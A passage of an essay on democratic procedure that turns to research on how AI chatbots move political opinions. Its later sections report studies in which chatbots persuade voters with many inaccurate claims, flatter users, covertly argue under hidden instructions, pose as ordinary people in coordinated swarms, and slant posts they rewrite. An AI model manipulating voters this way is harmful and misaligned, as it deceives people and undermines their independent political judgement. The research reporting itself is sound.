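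In an invented example, a country where half the people are comfortable and half are poor votes on housing benefit, and only those who pass a test of political knowledge may vote. Without such knowledge, comfortable people vote correctly 45 per cent of the time and poor people, who know what the benefit does, 65 per cent. Knowledge adds 10 points for everyone. If 80 per cent of the comfortable and 20 per cent of the poor pass, those who pass vote correctly 59 per cent of the time (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75), while those who fail would do so 61 per cent of the time (0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 65). The test therefore selects the worse group of voters, even though knowledge improves each person's vote. It also excludes most of the poor, who would notice first when a rule did harm, much as the forestry groups excluded women.

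Nobody knows how often real elections look like this. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no reason to expect epistocracy to do better than universal suffrage, and they accept that their argument does not show the reverse. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the reasoning behind demographic objections also applies beyond epistocracy.

Brennan answers that actual democracies also favour the advantaged, who are more likely to vote, and that his first two systems favour them less. Enlightened preference voting uses the same kind of calculation as Bartels's estimate of how fully informed Americans would have voted. By that estimate, an incumbent with 52 per cent of the votes could lose office. The majority would then be told what Rousseau tells the outvoted citizen, that they had been wrong about what they really wanted. Brennan proposes publishing the data so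 that newspapers and political scientists can check the calculation, but they would still disagree about which statistical model to use. If a majority voted to dismiss a government and the model kept it in office, the country would fail Popper's test.

The lottery is the strongest of these rivals. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends it and argues that universal suffrage is not uniquely justified. If someone who isn't chosen asks why others were, the answer is that she had the same chance, which is nearly as good as Waldron's answer. But somebody has to design the training for those chosen, and it is easier to steer a few thousand people in a classroom than a whole electorate.

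### When nobody is sure which values are right

Most of these arguments treat citizens as confident people who disagree. Many citizens are also unsure, often about values, such as how much a foetus matters, rather than facts. There can be a right answer despite this uncertainty, just as Waldron argues that there can be a truth about rights despite disagreement.

Uncertainty about values gives even the winners a reason to want a procedure that can reverse their decision. Suppose that half a country is 70 per cent sure of one view of abortion and the other half is 70 per cent sure of the opposite. If one view is right, half the people are right, so on average they are overconfident by 20 points. Someone with no special reason to think she is an exception should lower her confidence towards 50 per cent. Giving her side permanent control would then be roughly an even bet between always having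 the right laws and never having them. A procedure under which each side wins about half the time gives about the same expected result without the risk of being wrong for ever, and a better one if people learn from experience.

This hedge has a drawback for anyone who stays at 70 per cent, since permanent control would give her the right laws more often on average. The hedge also depends on how people vote. If nineteen voters in twenty share a moral mistake, a majority vote gives no weight to the possibility that they are wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced the same problem in 2009, when he suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine the theories as parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to her confidence in each. He had the delegates bargain as though each party's share of the votes were its chance of winning, because under plain majority voting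 the delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others.

Minorities are most exposed when the majority is wrong. Suppose a policy would bring most people a small benefit, worth 1 in total, but has a 10 per cent chance of being a grave wrong to a few, with a net loss of 20. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, so even someone who thinks it very probably harmless should oppose it. A majority vote reflects this calculation only if voters make it, and those who would benefit have a reason to overlook the risk. Moral uncertainty therefore supports combining equal procedure with some rights that a simple majority cannot remove.

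### Rights, courts and disobedience

In a 1959 referendum open only to men, Swiss voters chose by 66.9 per cent to 33.1 to keep excluding women from federal elections. The argument for accepting defeat gave Swiss women no reason to accept this result. According to Christiano's theory, this is because the men's authority depended on women having an equal say, which the decision denied them.

When it is less clear whether a majority has gone too far, somebody has to decide. Waldron opposes giving courts the last word, because judges also disagree about rights and settle the matter by voting. Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, notes that the US Supreme Court partly overturned a campaign finance law in 2010 by five votes to four, after the House had passed it by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. An outvoted citizen who asks why nine unelected people should decide gets a much worse answer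 than she would if she asked the same about a legislature. Waldron also thinks American courts used their power against rights when they struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

Waldron thinks that people use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" too loosely. Losing a vote about rights is not in itself tyranny. A man who voted to keep Ireland's abortion ban in 2018 lost the vote, but the new law took away none of his own rights. Tyranny is a danger when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, especially if this keeps happening to a group that the rest of society dislikes and will not ally with. Waldron accepts that his case against letting courts strike down laws fails there. He adds that courts will help such a group only if judges are less prejudiced than voters, and that American segregation ended only after Congress, as well as the courts,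 had acted against it.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that courts and legislatures should both have a veto, even if courts are no better at judging rights. If each would miss one violation in five, independently of the other, only one in twenty-five would get past both. But if each also wrongly blocked one good law in ten, together they would block nearly two in ten. Fallon's argument succeeds if missing a violation is usually worse than blocking a good law, and the labour laws show that a blocked law may itself protect someone's rights. *Democracy and Judicial Review* instead defends courts because they let individuals assert their rights against the government much as they do against one another, whether or not this leads to better decisions.

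Some places limit judicial review without abolishing it. Nebraska requires five of its seven supreme court judges to agree to strike down a law. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but Parliament decides whether to change it. Waldron does not object to this weaker kind of review, which seems the best fit for a country where minorities can usually find allies. Where they cannot, a court with the power to overturn laws is justified even though it reduces equality.

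A citizen who has lost in the legislature and in court can still break the law openly. If Viehoff is right, disobedience claims a larger say than other people have. But a protester who acts in public, avoids violence and accepts the punishment claims much less, because she is asking the majority to think again and leaving the decision to it. Peter Singer argued along these lines in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), and distinguished such a plea from an attempt to force the majority to give way. Martin Luther King, writing from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, had the further justification that many of the people subject to the segregation laws had never had a vote on them.

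The British campaign against the poll tax shows how hard it can be to apply Singer's distinction between asking the majority to reconsider and coercing it. Some people refused to pay, said so publicly and went to prison, which was a plea to reconsider. Millions more did not pay, and made the tax very difficult to collect whatever the majority thought of it. In Scotland, where the governing party had few seats to lose, non-payers could reply that nobody had listened to their pleas.

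## How far AI can move political opinions

Besides learning about politics from their own lives, other people, newspapers and parties, many voters now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. If these systems push many people's opinions in the same direction, they become a common source, like the newspaper that a fifth of the electorate copied, and a majority may be no more reliable than the systems themselves. How serious this is depends partly on how far AI can move opinions.

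AI can influence voters in three ways. A campaign, company or government can instruct a model to persuade people. A voter can ask a chatbot an ordinary question and get an answer with an unintended slant. People who use AI to help them write about politics can end up expressing, and perhaps believing, what it suggested. Researchers have measured deliberate persuasion far more thoroughly than the other two.

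### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

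In the British study, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by about 9. Reading a 200-word message from a model also changed opinions, but a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) had found, with 4,829 people, that reading messages from a model can change opinions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction, but the advantage in the British study was only three or four points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

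Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.6 more points. The further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised one small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o, so highly persuasive AI is not confined to a few rich companies.

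Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. This is reassuring, because many people had feared that AI would win arguments by tailoring them to each voter. The most effective instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to a person's moral values did worse than either.

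Many of the models' claims were inaccurate, though. An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with professionals on a sample, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

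Being false does not seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply twenty facts about a narrow question runs out of true ones. If so, a campaign that insisted on accuracy would be somewhat less persuasive, but only because it would have fewer claims to make.

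### Conversations before real elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). They recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before the 2025 elections in their countries. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that conversations of about six minutes shifted Americans' candidate preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

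The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people named a candidate when their chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
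| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so each chatbot's own effect was smaller. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, the American gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before. Opinions moved much further on a less familiar question. When a chatbot argued for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points, according to PsyPost.

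Facts mattered here too. Among Canadians whose chatbot supported Poilievre, his share rose by 7.2 points if the chatbot could cite facts and by 2.5 if it could not. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary on the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worried that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. The chatbots were told to be truthful, so rival campaigns could use the same honest instructions and still spread different amounts of misinformation.

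### Adverts, canvassers and debaters

An effect of a few points matters more if it exceeds what existing campaign methods achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two experiments on 19,145 people. Chatbots added 20.3 percentage points to the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds added 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a minimum wage increase gained 13.6 points. A survey fault left the video on that issue blank, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

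The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges, so some of their advantage over advertisements may come from having more time to make their case. Advertisements also reach millions of people who never chose to discuss the minimum wage.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of people, GPT-5 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Telling the models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11. The finding that facts persuade best therefore holds for only some models.

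Expert humans did no better than the adverts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and several kinds of people persuaded participants in text conversations about British policy. The best human persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
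|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues for about eight hours each, and had helped choose them. Eight more hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. But when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

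The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 per conversation when it could write at length and 12 when it could not. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

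Even 1.9 points is a large effect for one chat of about 14 minutes, and makes it unlikely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign would gain far more from a conversation in the last week before an election than from one in the spring, and voters would forget most of the argument well before they could next vote on the government.

### What the experiments leave out

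Researchers pay participants for their attention. In the election experiments, they also told participants that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, voters can close the chat, and most never open one to talk about politics.

Nobody in these experiments argues against the chatbot, either. In a campaign, the opposing party would answer its claims, offer its own chatbot, or attack the source. Attacking the source could work, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that people who think a model is politically biased are harder for it to persuade. The measured change in opinion may also depend partly on when researchers ask. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study that asked people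 for their opinion after every message. About half hardly moved, and the rest shifted a good deal early on, then drifted part of the way back before the conversation ended.

Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant giving a name and email address on another website. Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in the two experiments. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Arguments full of facts changed opinions most but were the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

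Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Chatbots may therefore affect elections more by getting supporters to the polls than by converting opponents. Lin and colleagues found a hint of this in the United States, where people who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them rated themselves two to three points more likely to vote. These were only their own predictions, though, and voting usually takes more effort than signing a petition.

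### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The best test outside these conditions is a field experiment that came out three weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, as in a survey experiment.

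Eight weeks of quiet argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a measure combining three questions, the quiet argument had a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The effect behind the 21-point figure is nearly the same size as the 12 points or so in the British experiments. On the American participants' five-point scale, the open conversation moved the average by 0.49, about 12 per cent of the distance from one end to the other. The 21-point figure is larger because many people sit near the middle, where a modest shift is enough to move them from neutral to in favour. The quiet argument moved the average by 0.05, or about 1 per cent of the scale.

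The quiet method failed partly because the chatbot had few openings to make its argument. After five weeks, a third of the users had seen the argument, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it, and the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. When it did, it wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these exchanges did not change their views more, so brief mentions also seem to have little effect.

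Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a small gain in influence.

The experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a hidden instruction could easily sway an electorate. But it covered one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. The researchers expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues, though they point out that effects of the size they found could still matter in a close election.

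Political chats with AI are rare, but campaigns can start them by text message, as some did in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day. Some only record what voters care about, and others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them although he is "personally pretty against AI". Voters still have to reply and keep reading, without being paid to.

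### Asking a chatbot about the ballot

Some voters consult chatbots on their own, without being targeted by a campaign. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from Trump's movement. On immigration, it listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions but gave him much less about her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because she had published less on the subject.

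Even when a chatbot properly declines to guess, a voter may come away with a fuller picture of one candidate than the other. Yamil Velez, who led the field experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he suspected current tools help more vocal candidates. This unintended slant probably favours incumbents and well-funded campaigns.

Chatbots can also slant towards the person asking. Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that voters might leave a conversation more confident in their existing views without having learned much. An AI that confirms what each person already thinks could make people harder to correct, but it would not move the whole electorate in one direction.

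A slant in one direction would be more worrying, and there is some evidence of it. In 2024, before Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss him and Trump with chatbots that had not been told to favour either. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots favour certain parties when people ask how to vote. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose project Hsu describes in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy in the midterms.

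*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR the day before the 2026 midterms, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots in October for a non-profit organisation. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9 per cent were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, and ChatGPT to a tenth. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when testers pressed them. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

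A fair test compares chatbots with whatever voters would otherwise use. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots corrected false stories from foreign governments about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that British people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet. Velez said that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a search engine, but AI tools were becoming more accurate.

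Nobody knows how many Americans consulted a chatbot before voting. About half of adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center, and about 42 per cent of those, or roughly a fifth of all adults, use them to search for information of any kind. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, reports a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Their most common purposes were to summarise news or political topics (44 per cent) and to check claims (43 per cent).

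Velez and colleagues stress that such conversations are rare, citing Anthropic's finding that in the last week of September 2026 about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of voters. If someone has ten conversations a week and asks about the ballot once in the ten weeks before an election, that is 1 per cent of their conversations. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 general election, when fewer people used chatbots than now.

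### Help with writing

An AI writing assistant may influence people's political opinions even if they don't think of it as a source of opinions. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts and the views they reported afterwards both leaned towards that side. They may have been persuaded by the suggestions or by reading their own words.

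An assistant that helps with tone may not have this effect. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each online argument an AI that suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages. The other person thought better of the conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither changed their position on the policy. The two studies are compatible because their assistants had different purposes. Writing help can probably move opinions when it supplies the opinion, but the evidence is too thin to say how far or for how long.

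### The case against alarm

Felix Simon, of the University of Oxford, and Sacha Altay, of the University of Zurich, made the best-known case against alarm in a 2025 essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They saw little sign that AI had decided any of the many elections of 2024. They argued that people already had far more political material, true and false, than they would ever read, so making it easier to produce changes little. Most voters have firm loyalties and limited interest, and campaigns have always struggled to persuade them. Simon and Altay also think alarm about AI distracts people from older threats to elections, such as politicians who lie about the results. Simon repeated the advice not to panic in September 2026, in an article that nonetheless called AI "a worryingly-good persuader".

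Persuasion by AI would probably gain a campaign too few votes to change most elections. A campaign's gain is roughly the share of voters it reaches multiplied by the share of those who change their vote. If it drew 5 per cent of American voters into a conversation as effective as the one for Harris, it would gain 5 per cent of 2.1 points, or about a tenth of a point, before the effect faded or the other side replied. That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of nearly six million decided the presidency, but few elections are so close.

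The case against alarm rests on evidence that persuasive conversations are rare and their effects short-lived. The absence of visible effects in 2024 is weaker support, because nobody could detect a shift of a tenth of a point in an election result. The same is true of the 2026 midterms. Persuasive conversations could quickly become more common. If voters start asking one assistant about their taxes, their rent and their ballot, they will give it many more chances to persuade them than the participants in the field experiment did.

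## What AI influence does to elections as a check on error

The claims in the case for democratic procedure depend on voters' judgement to very different degrees, and Popper's hardly depends on it at all. Even if a chatbot leads people to choose badly, they can still dismiss a government as long as officials count the votes honestly and defeated governments leave.

AI could do more harm to Przeworski's bargain, which fails when the losers of an election have too little chance of winning later. A governing party that controlled the most persuasive AI in the country could reduce that chance without tampering with any votes. The bargain also works better if people believe the count reflects each side's real strength. A party whose supporters have seen thousands of accounts backing it online, most of them fake, may expect to win easily and take its defeat as proof that somebody cheated.

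The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI drafts a ballot initiative for mass deportations, finds people to sign it, and argues for it online while posing as worried mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Altman thinks the losers could reasonably doubt that the result was a genuine democratic decision, even if the vote was technically fair. Losers have always had something to blame, such as money or the newspapers, but this suspicion would be harder to dispel because nobody could show how many votes the AI had changed.

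### Judging rulers with AI's help

The claim that elections correct mistakes depends much more on voters' judgment. In the simple model of voters and rulers, if half of all replacements are good, the share of time under good rulers equals *q*, the chance that the electorate judges its ruler correctly. If AI cut *q* from 0.7 to 0.4, the country would have good rulers 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, and the average spell under bad rulers would last 5 terms instead of 2.9.

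These numbers are invented, but a small shift in votes would be enough to cause such a fall, because *q* measures how often the electorate as a whole chooses the better side, and many elections are close. Suppose the better side averages 52.1 per cent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 4 points between elections. It then wins 70 per cent of the time. If AI takes 3.1 points from it at every election, it wins 40 per cent of the time. The campaign chatbots in Canada and Poland moved stated votes by roughly 3 to 5 points in either direction, though only among people who had talked to them.

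However, an AI is more likely to favour one party regardless of merit than to always hurt the better side, and a party slant will help the better side about half the time. In the same example, a party slant of 3.1 points lowers *q* only from 0.70 to 0.65, because the elections it tips to the better side offset most of those it tips to the other side.

The effect also depends on which rulers the slant protects. The table uses the same model with invented probabilities and again assumes that half of all replacements are good.

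| What the AI does | Voters keep a good ruler | Voters remove a bad ruler | Time under good rulers | Average spell under bad rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.9 terms |
| Misleads voters about every ruler | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5.0 terms |
| Helps whoever is in office | 90% | 50% | 83% | 4.0 terms |
| Helps only bad rulers | 70% | 10% | 25% | 20.0 terms |

Today's chatbots may help incumbents, because incumbents publish more of the material that chatbots draw on. In the model, this raises the average quality of government, since good rulers rarely lose by accident, but it also makes periods of bad government longer. The last row shows the alarming case, a country where good rulers leave the AI alone and bad ones take control of it. With four-year terms, the average period of bad government there lasts eighty years.

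The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a broader version of this argument in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, reports that he sorts institutions by whether they can find and fix their own mistakes. Science often can and democracy largely can, while religion often cannot and totalitarianism largely cannot. In a totalitarian system all information flows to the centre, which cannot handle it properly and has no way to correct the serious mistakes that follow. The review adds that AI would be "a recipe for non-correction" if it replaced every other source of information, because it does not detect the gaps in its own knowledge.

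Newspapers, like AI systems, have blind spots, but rival papers can point them out. The danger is that AI could replace every other source of information, which it cannot easily do. People who have lost their jobs or had their kitchens flooded have evidence that did not come from a chatbot. AI matters more for slow failures that show up only in statistics, which elections were already bad at correcting.

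Harari's recent warnings are more sensational. The headline of Jiménez Barca's El País interview, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath". The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports him saying that fascism is not the worst case because it "is still human". His argument about correction does not need AI to have motives, because an AI with no aims could prevent correction if everybody consulted it about everything and nobody checked its answers.

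### Ten thousand voters and one adviser

A popular chatbot could limit a majority's reliability just as the widely copied newspaper did. Suppose, in another invented example, that 10,001 voters are each right 52 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is almost always right. Now suppose that one voter in ten copies an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. When the AI is wrong, only about 47 per cent of the votes are right (0.9 × 52), so the majority is wrong too. The majority is now right only about 80 per cent of the time, even though the voters who copy the AI are right more often than before.

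| Voters who copy the AI | Majority right if the others are right 52% of the time | Majority right if the others are right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | more than 99.9% | 2% |
| 2% | 99% | 41% |
| 4% | 89% | 79% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% |

In a very large electorate where independent voters are each right 52 per cent of the time, the majority will side with the AI if more than about 4 per cent of voters follow it. When the AI is wrong, the other 96 per cent of voters produce a correct vote share of only 0.96 × 52, which is just under 50 per cent. Among 10,001 voters, chance can still change the result near that threshold, so it takes a following of about 6 per cent.

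The last column shows the opposite effect. If voters are right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and the same AI raises that to 80 per cent. Both kinds of electorate probably exist within one country. A common adviser would help most on technical questions such as tariffs, where voters may do worse than a coin toss, and would do the most harm when voters judge whether the government has failed.

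Copying is a much stronger effect than any that researchers have measured. If 4 per cent of voters copy the AI when it is wrong, the right side loses 2 points. If the 13 per cent of British voters who consulted chatbots around the 2024 election had each used one with a 5-point effect, like the most persuasive Canadian campaign chatbots, the result would have shifted by about 0.65 points, a third of the shift in the example. Ordinary chatbots are not designed to win votes, so their real effect was presumably smaller. But an electorate that was right 50.5 per cent of the time would fall below 50 per cent after losing less than a point.

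### Voices that only seem independent

Voters can also share a source without knowing it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. It defines a swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated themselves, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that vary their slang, faces and posting times are harder to catch.

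The researchers fear that a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus", in which many people seem to have reached the same view separately. When such agreement is real, it is good evidence. Suppose ten strangers independently conclude that a claim is true, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. For a reader with no prior opinion, the odds that the claim is true are about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). If one person runs all ten accounts, the reader has only one person's opinion, and the odds are 3 to 2, or worse if that person is lying. A swarm can therefore persuade readers without arguing well, as long as its accounts seem to belong to different people.

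The harm AI influence could do to elections is still mostly a forecast. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human operators held such campaigns back, and that AI could remove those limits. They say the harms would depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond.

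Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed teams first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume, translation and invented personas. Their cases are Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and a restricted press already make it hard to know what people think. Only 36 per cent of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But journalists, officials and politicians are among those online, and they may mistake agreement between fake accounts for national opinion and repeat it on the radio, where online corrections will not reach listeners.

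Defending against swarms has drawbacks too. Once people know that many accounts are fake, anyone can dismiss a genuine critic as a bot. Readers may also retreat to famous names and verified accounts, which would concentrate attention on a few voices and leave voters relying on another common source.

### A slant that spreads through a network

AI can tilt public debate without any fake accounts, because real people use it to write and interpret posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave people's posts and arguments on 13 contested topics to nine language models from five families. They asked the models to improve the posts, or to draft new ones from the arguments, while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

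The researchers asked what would happen if such a system mediated communication between users of a social network. In their model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person repeatedly updates her opinion by averaging her starting opinion with the ones she reads, and her stubbornness, λ, is the weight she gives to her starting opinion. The AI changes every opinion *x* that she reads to *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, which pulls it towards the AI's neutral point, ν. This has the same effect as giving everybody an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind.

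If the AI edited everyone's starting opinion just once, the average would change by (1 − *m*) times the distance from the starting average to ν. But people absorb the edited opinions, express them, and have them edited again. When everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the long-run change in the average is the one-off change multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

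For an invented example, take λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, and let the average opinion start at 0.45, slightly against. One round of editing adds 0.035, leaving the average still against. The formula multiplies this shift by 1.9, so the long-run average is 0.52, slightly in favour. If people are less stubborn, with λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average ends at 0.62.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using slants estimated from one of the models they had tested. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a shift is most likely to change who wins a vote.

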